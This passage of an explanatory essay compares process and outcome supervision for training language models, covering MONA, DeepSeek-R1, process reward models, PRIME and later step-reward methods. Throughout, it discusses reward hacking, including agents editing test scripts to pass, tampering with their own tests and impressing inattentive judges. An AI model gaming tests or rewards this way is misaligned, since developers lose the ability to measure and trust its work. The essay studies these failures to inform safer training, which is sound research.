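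Byrnes was more pessimistic about Karnofsky's version, in which people approve actions in advance. Byrnes thought the alignment tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which were not very good at figuring things out, but would become very large as AI came closer to being able to transform the world.

**The auditor lacks context.** Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory tempers steel at. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to understand the design and a good deal of metallurgy to know that. Because the AI has no goal of its own to finish the airplane, the auditor has to pick this proposal out of perhaps a million that look much like it, and confirming that the email is reasonable isn't enough to do that.

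**Exploration is hard to justify in advance.** Much of the work in a difficult project is finding things out, and outsiders often find it hard to see why one question should be investigated before another. An auditor may therefore reject a useful investigation as a waste of time.

**Good moves may be impossible to explain.** AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised expert commentators but turned out to be strong. Professional players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves in AlphaGo's style. A judge rating move 37 in advance might well have marked it down, while outcome training rewarded AlphaGo only for winning. Byrnes accepts that long, AI-assisted audits would reduce this problem, and that people may want to rule out actions they can't understand, but still counts it as a drawback.

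These objections apply much more to approving an agent's actions than to grading the lines of a mathematical solution. The later evidence comes mostly from mathematics, so it tests Byrnes's prediction only indirectly.

### When the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training, but they designed it for cases where the developer distrusts the measurement. In their coding environment, ordinary agents scored higher than MONA agents on tests the agents wrote themselves but lower on hidden tests, so MONA improved real performance even though it reduced measured reward.

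This also implies that a developer with a reliable reward has little reason to use MONA. In early 2025, a commenter asked why companies were not already using MONA if it produced capable agents. Shah replied that serious reward hacking was still rare, especially over several steps, so developers probably didn't want to use the method yet. Shah would not speculate about particular companies, but did not think any laboratory was so efficient that its choices proved an idea wouldn't work.

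The same commenter worried that agents would learn to impress their judges and become useless at real tasks. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive judge might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but the judge can see what has happened so far and should then approve going back. Shah expected an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. For computer use, Shah would also let the judge see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. This slightly relaxes the strict rule against judging actions by their observed consequences, but it reduces simple mistakes.

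Another commenter asked whether a MONA agent would perform better than its judge would by choosing the actions directly. If it didn't, there would be no point in training it. The MONA team replied that true performance had risen during training in the loan environment, where the agent and the monitor started as the same model. But some of the reward there came from the correct loan decisions in the dataset, so this is weak evidence that an agent trained on approval alone can surpass its judge.

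### How answer checks trained reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, but it did not say what the rewards were.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained language model, without first training it on human examples of reasoning. A program gave the model one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. The program compared final answers in mathematics with a key and ran tests on code, and nothing scored the content of the reasoning.

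For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and consider only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, including any mistakes in a successful solution and any good ideas in a failed one.

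With this crude signal, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and words associated with checking and reconsidering became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had left out human examples because it thought they might limit exploration, and the result fits that theory. It also resembles Byrnes's point about move 37, since nobody had to approve of a way of reasoning before it could succeed.

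For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added human-style examples and further training, and it scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, about level with o1. DeepSeek says the two models took 147,000 GPU hours in total, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This leaves out the much larger cost of the pretrained model they started from.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports a small test of how making reasoning more readable affects performance. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. When the company tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in programming. Keeping to one language is a much weaker requirement than making every step convincing to a judge.

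Outcome supervision also had drawbacks. Checking software engineering work took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on it, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's earlier model. Slow feedback is one of the situations where advocates of process supervision expected step scores to help most.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and listed three problems with them in its January 2025 report:

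1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
3. A model that learns to score steps invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the rest of the training.

The third problem is consistent with the collapses other researchers saw in their experiments. DeepSeek added that its failure did not prove the method can't produce a good reasoning model.

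DeepSeek's third objection applies to learned judges of any kind, although people often cite the decision as evidence against process supervision specifically. For the same reason, DeepSeek also refused to use outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It preferred programs that are harder to fool, but these only help where a program can check the answer. The decision also concerned lines of reasoning, so it offers no direct evidence about approving an agent's actions before they take effect.

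It is unclear how far other laboratories agree. A month after the report, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that leading models depended mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and had not shown meaningful progress with step rewards, citing DeepSeek's report and one other publication. Companies that keep their methods secret may have used step scorers. OpenAI published the best-known study of process reward models 16 months before it released o1, but it didn't disclose in the o1 announcement whether it had used one.

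### Rewarding progress toward the answer

Other researchers have made step rewards more competitive, in some cases by changing what they measure. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the idea that a step score should mainly say whether a line is correct. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong lines before it finds the answer. They score the progress a step makes:

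progress = chance of a correct final answer after the step − chance before the step

To estimate these chances, a second model called the prover tries to finish the solution from each point. A scorer then learns to predict the results, and training adds the progress score to the ordinary outcome reward.

How much the extra term helps depends on the prover. If the model served as its own prover, the term would produce the same update as outcome training alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed from almost anywhere. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success after one step and a 20 percent chance after another. A prover that keeps the best of four attempts succeeds 34 and 59 percent of the time, which widens the gap between the steps. With 32 attempts it succeeds 97 and 99.9 percent of the time, and the gap nearly disappears. When Setlur and colleagues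 rewarded a strong prover's chance of success directly, without subtracting its chance before the step, the model learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

With a suitable prover, reinforcement learning needed one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6 percent higher. Earlier scorers trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 percent. The experiments used Google's small Gemma models. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a weaker model can provide useful step scores for a stronger one.

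But the scores come entirely from final answers, so they reward tampering just as rollout labels do. In the program repair task, if the prover's chance of passing the tests starts at 25 percent, a useful diagnostic step that raises it to 37.5 percent scores 0.125, while editing the test script raises it to 100 percent and scores 0.75. The agent might also learn to tamper sooner than it would from outcome rewards alone, because it would get credit for opening the test folder even if that attempt later failed.

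### Step rewards without step labels

PRIME, the method that Cui and colleagues introduced, avoids step labels altogether. Its scorer is a language model that starts as a copy of the model in training. The developer also keeps a second, frozen copy as a reference. The reward for token yₜ, given the text before it, is

r(yₜ) = β log [p_scorer(yₜ) ÷ p_reference(yₜ)]

where β is a small constant, 0.05 in the experiments. If the scorer assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference assigns it 0.3, the token earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the probabilities are the other way round, it loses the same amount. Adding up all the tokens gives a score for the whole response, and training pushes this total up for correct final answers and down for wrong ones. The credit for individual tokens comes as a by-product.

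The scorer needs only checks of final answers to train, so it can keep learning from the model's latest attempts. This addresses DeepSeek's complaints about labels and retraining. Cui and colleagues found that updating the scorer was essential, since a fixed one did worse. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for training on outcomes alone. They estimated that PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient.

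These results come from a model in the Qwen2.5-Math family. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these models improve substantially even when their rewards are random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models do not. This makes PRIME's improvement over its starting point hard to interpret. The comparison with outcome training is more informative because both runs started from the same model, but it would be stronger if it were repeated on other model families.

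Later comparisons moderately favor step rewards. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested PRIME and three other step rewards against an outcome baseline. The step rewards did better in all eight comparisons on image tasks and seven of eight on text, but stayed close to the baseline on video. The paper's own method, which changes the prompts but not the reward, did better than all four. Rewarding every token may also be too fine-grained. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level rewards fit their training data but often generalize poorly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found token-level rewards less effective than whole-step rewards for agents that act over many turns.

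PRIME's scorer comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement. Those labels came from rollouts, so they contained much the same kind of information as the final answers. The experiment therefore does not show whether human judgments of the steps would have helped.

Cui and colleagues say that updating the scorer fundamentally mitigates reward hacking. The claim is reasonable for a model exploiting an outdated scorer in mathematics, where it can't change the answer key, but it doesn't extend to an agent that can alter its own tests. Each time the agent tampered successfully, it would get a positive outcome label, and the updated scorer would learn to reward the tokens that led to that label.

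### Whether step labels are statistically necessary

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward for each attempt. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then trains a policy on those estimates. If the estimated step rewards predict the value of a policy, the error is at most on the order of

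H³ᐟ² × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage, or how much more often the policy takes some action in some situation than that action appears there in the data. With everything else fixed, a task with twice as many steps needs about eight times as many attempts for the same bound.

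This is encouraging for outcome supervision, because people had expected the required data to grow exponentially. If a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the choices in the data are random, only about one attempt in a million follows any particular sequence. But each option at each step appears in half the attempts, so C is only 2 if earlier choices don't affect which situation comes next. Jia and colleagues show that coverage of individual steps is enough. They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

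They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward. An advantage is how much an action improves on a policy's usual chance of success, and Setlur and colleagues measure this with their prover. Using the chance of success itself as the reward may give worse results. A reward that is optimal in this sense eventually leads to the right policy, but it may still be slow to learn from.

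The coverage assumption is hard to meet on long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task where a model would need more than 12 million attempts to succeed once, and a model can't learn from an outcome reward that is always zero. The paper proposes rewarding the model for reaching intermediate states closer to the goal, but a developer has to design those states. If the final answer is the only rewarded state, the method is the same as ordinary outcome training.

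Jia and colleagues also make an assumption that matters more for safety, which is that the total reward is exactly the sum of the true step rewards. Both kinds of supervision then measure the same thing, so the theorem shows that a learner can recover step scores that the outcome already contains. If a judge would disapprove of editing a test script but the test result rewards it, the judge has information that no amount of outcome data could supply.

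### Long agent tasks in 2026

Step rewards have become more attractive as agents take on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, explains that as tasks get longer, a single reward at the end provides a sparser and noisier signal for each step. It calls credit assignment the field's central technical problem. Most of the step-reward methods it discusses try to get detailed feedback without human labels for each step.

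Several recent methods do this by redistributing the final reward. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the results that followed different actions in a group of attempts, and gives less weight to comparisons that later luck seems to explain. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, depending on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the text influences later parts, to estimate which earlier steps mattered. The final step then determines whether those steps are rewarded or penalized.

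In *ExpRL* (2026), a language model judge scores partial solutions by comparing them with a written reference solution. The developer uses these scores to prepare a model for later outcome training.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supervising steps on their own merits. Fixed programs score intermediate products by checking, for instance, whether a quotation appears in the source an agent cites or whether the two sides of a numerical equation match. Changing the label on the final answer would not change these scores. The scores are especially useful when all the attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, because GRPO then has no difference in outcome to learn from.

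| Method | Source of the step score | Does the score come from outcomes? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | Change in a prover's chance of success | Yes | 5 to 6 times the sample efficiency of an outcome reward model |
| PRIME | Scorer trained on final answers | Yes | 41.0% against 36.9% on seven benchmarks |
| *AdaStep* | Comparison of observed returns | Yes | Consistent gains on three agent benchmarks |
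| *AttnSR* | Attention, with the sign set by the final step | Yes | Better results on a simulated science benchmark, with 29.9% fewer interactions |
| *ExpRL* | Comparison with a reference solution | No | Prepares models for outcome training |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed checks of intermediate products | No | 60.18% against 57.73% on questions that require several sources |

The methods that derive their scores from outcomes give up the protection against tampering in exchange for faster learning. Xu and colleagues keep their checks independent, but they combine them with an outcome reward:

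step reward = w × outcome + (1 − w) × step score

The outcome term applies only at the last step. For the first 50 updates, the outcome weight w is 1, so training uses outcomes alone. After that, each group of attempts gets a random w between 0 and 1. Later rewards also count toward earlier steps. An agent that corrupted the final measurement would therefore still be rewarded for it, even if every intermediate check were sound.

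A developer could drop the outcome term and stop rewards from flowing backward, which would bring this method much closer to MONA. The checks would then have to cover everything that matters about a step. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, for example, but it can't easily tell whether the agent chose a useful source. The improvement of 2.45 percentage points does not show how well an agent trained this way would do.

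### Labels, judging and stability

The cost of step supervision depends mostly on who or what judges the steps. Training the scorer costs little by comparison. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that fine-tuning in the study by Lightman and colleagues took about 0.001 percent as much computing as pretraining. The roughly 800,000 human labels were the expensive part. Khalifa and colleagues later trained a scorer with about 8,000 labels, and PRIME needs none, but it does need an answer key.

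Automatic labels replace people with computing. Cui and colleagues say that estimating the value of each step from rollouts takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses. They avoid this expense, and *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, the page for their trained model, compares their costs with those of a Qwen model built on the same base:

| Resource | PRIME model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
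|---|---|---|
| Examples for training the reward model | 0 | 618,000 |
| Size of the reward model | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
| Questions used in reinforcement learning | 150,000 | 66,000 |
| Attempts per question | 4 | 32 |

PRIME therefore used about 600,000 attempts and Qwen about 2.1 million. The table shows that outcome-derived step rewards can be cheap, but not how much money they save, because the two projects differed in many other ways.

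Foresight approval could be much more expensive, because a judge has to think about each action's consequences. In a discussion of MONA, one commenter imagined training an agent on a trillion basic computer actions of about 10 tokens each, with three models debating each action for a total of 10,000 tokens. The judges would then write 1,000 times as much as the agent. Shah suggested that a step should contain perhaps 100 such actions, which would reduce the ratio to 10 if the debates stayed the same length. Shah also thought weak agents would not need a debate, and that one person or language model could judge them. Larger steps save money, but they give the agent more room to hack within a single step.

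Learned scorers can also make training less stable. As a model improves, its solutions look less like those its scorer learned from. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models can become increasingly out of date because they are expensive to update. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* ran three trials for each combination of model and reward. When a trial ended in reward hacking, the paper reported results from the last checkpoint saved before the hacking began. Results selected this way overstate what a developer would get without an independent test to show when to stop. One trial failed before its first checkpoint, even though its reward included an answer check.

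Outcome training avoids these problems only where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, and found that prolonged training against it raised the reward while programming performance fell. In the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, the company used such preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

### Practice in late 2026

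AI systems now do much harder work than the competition problems used in these comparisons. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming well, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* credits them with much of the recent progress in both. But the developers of the strongest models publish few details about their rewards, so outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from outcome training alone.

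Ought's prediction that developers would be drawn to training on outcomes has held up well in the training they have documented. The prediction that process supervision would be needed where no outcome is available is harder to assess, because developers have found other ways to train on such tasks. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, DeepSeek had people write examples for R1 to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

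Another common approach is a rubric-based reward. A person or model writes a list of criteria for a task, and a judge decides which of them a response meets. For the literature review on iron supplements, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States which kind of supplement it covers | 1 |
| Cites at least one relevant randomized trial | 3 |
| Mentions the risks of taking too much iron | 2 |
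| Makes no claim that the cited studies fail to support | 4 |

A review that meets every criterion except the last earns 6 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.6. The criteria resemble the checks in Ought's procedure, but the judge applies them to the finished review and not to each stage of the research. The criteria make the judge's task more specific than giving an overall rating, but a model could still earn the three points for a trial by citing one that has little to do with its conclusion.

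Moonshot AI describes a version of this in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). The model compares pairs of its own responses against rubrics, some of which target known forms of reward hacking. Moonshot keeps training the model as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping this will make its other judgments more accurate too.

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a valid proof and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. It trained one model to find flaws in proofs and grade each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 according to a rubric, and used those grades to train a model that writes proofs. To stop the grader from inventing flaws, another model checked whether the problems it reported were real. The grade depended on the quality of the argument, but each proof received a single grade rather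 than one for each step. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, when given a large amount of computation to check and revise its proofs.
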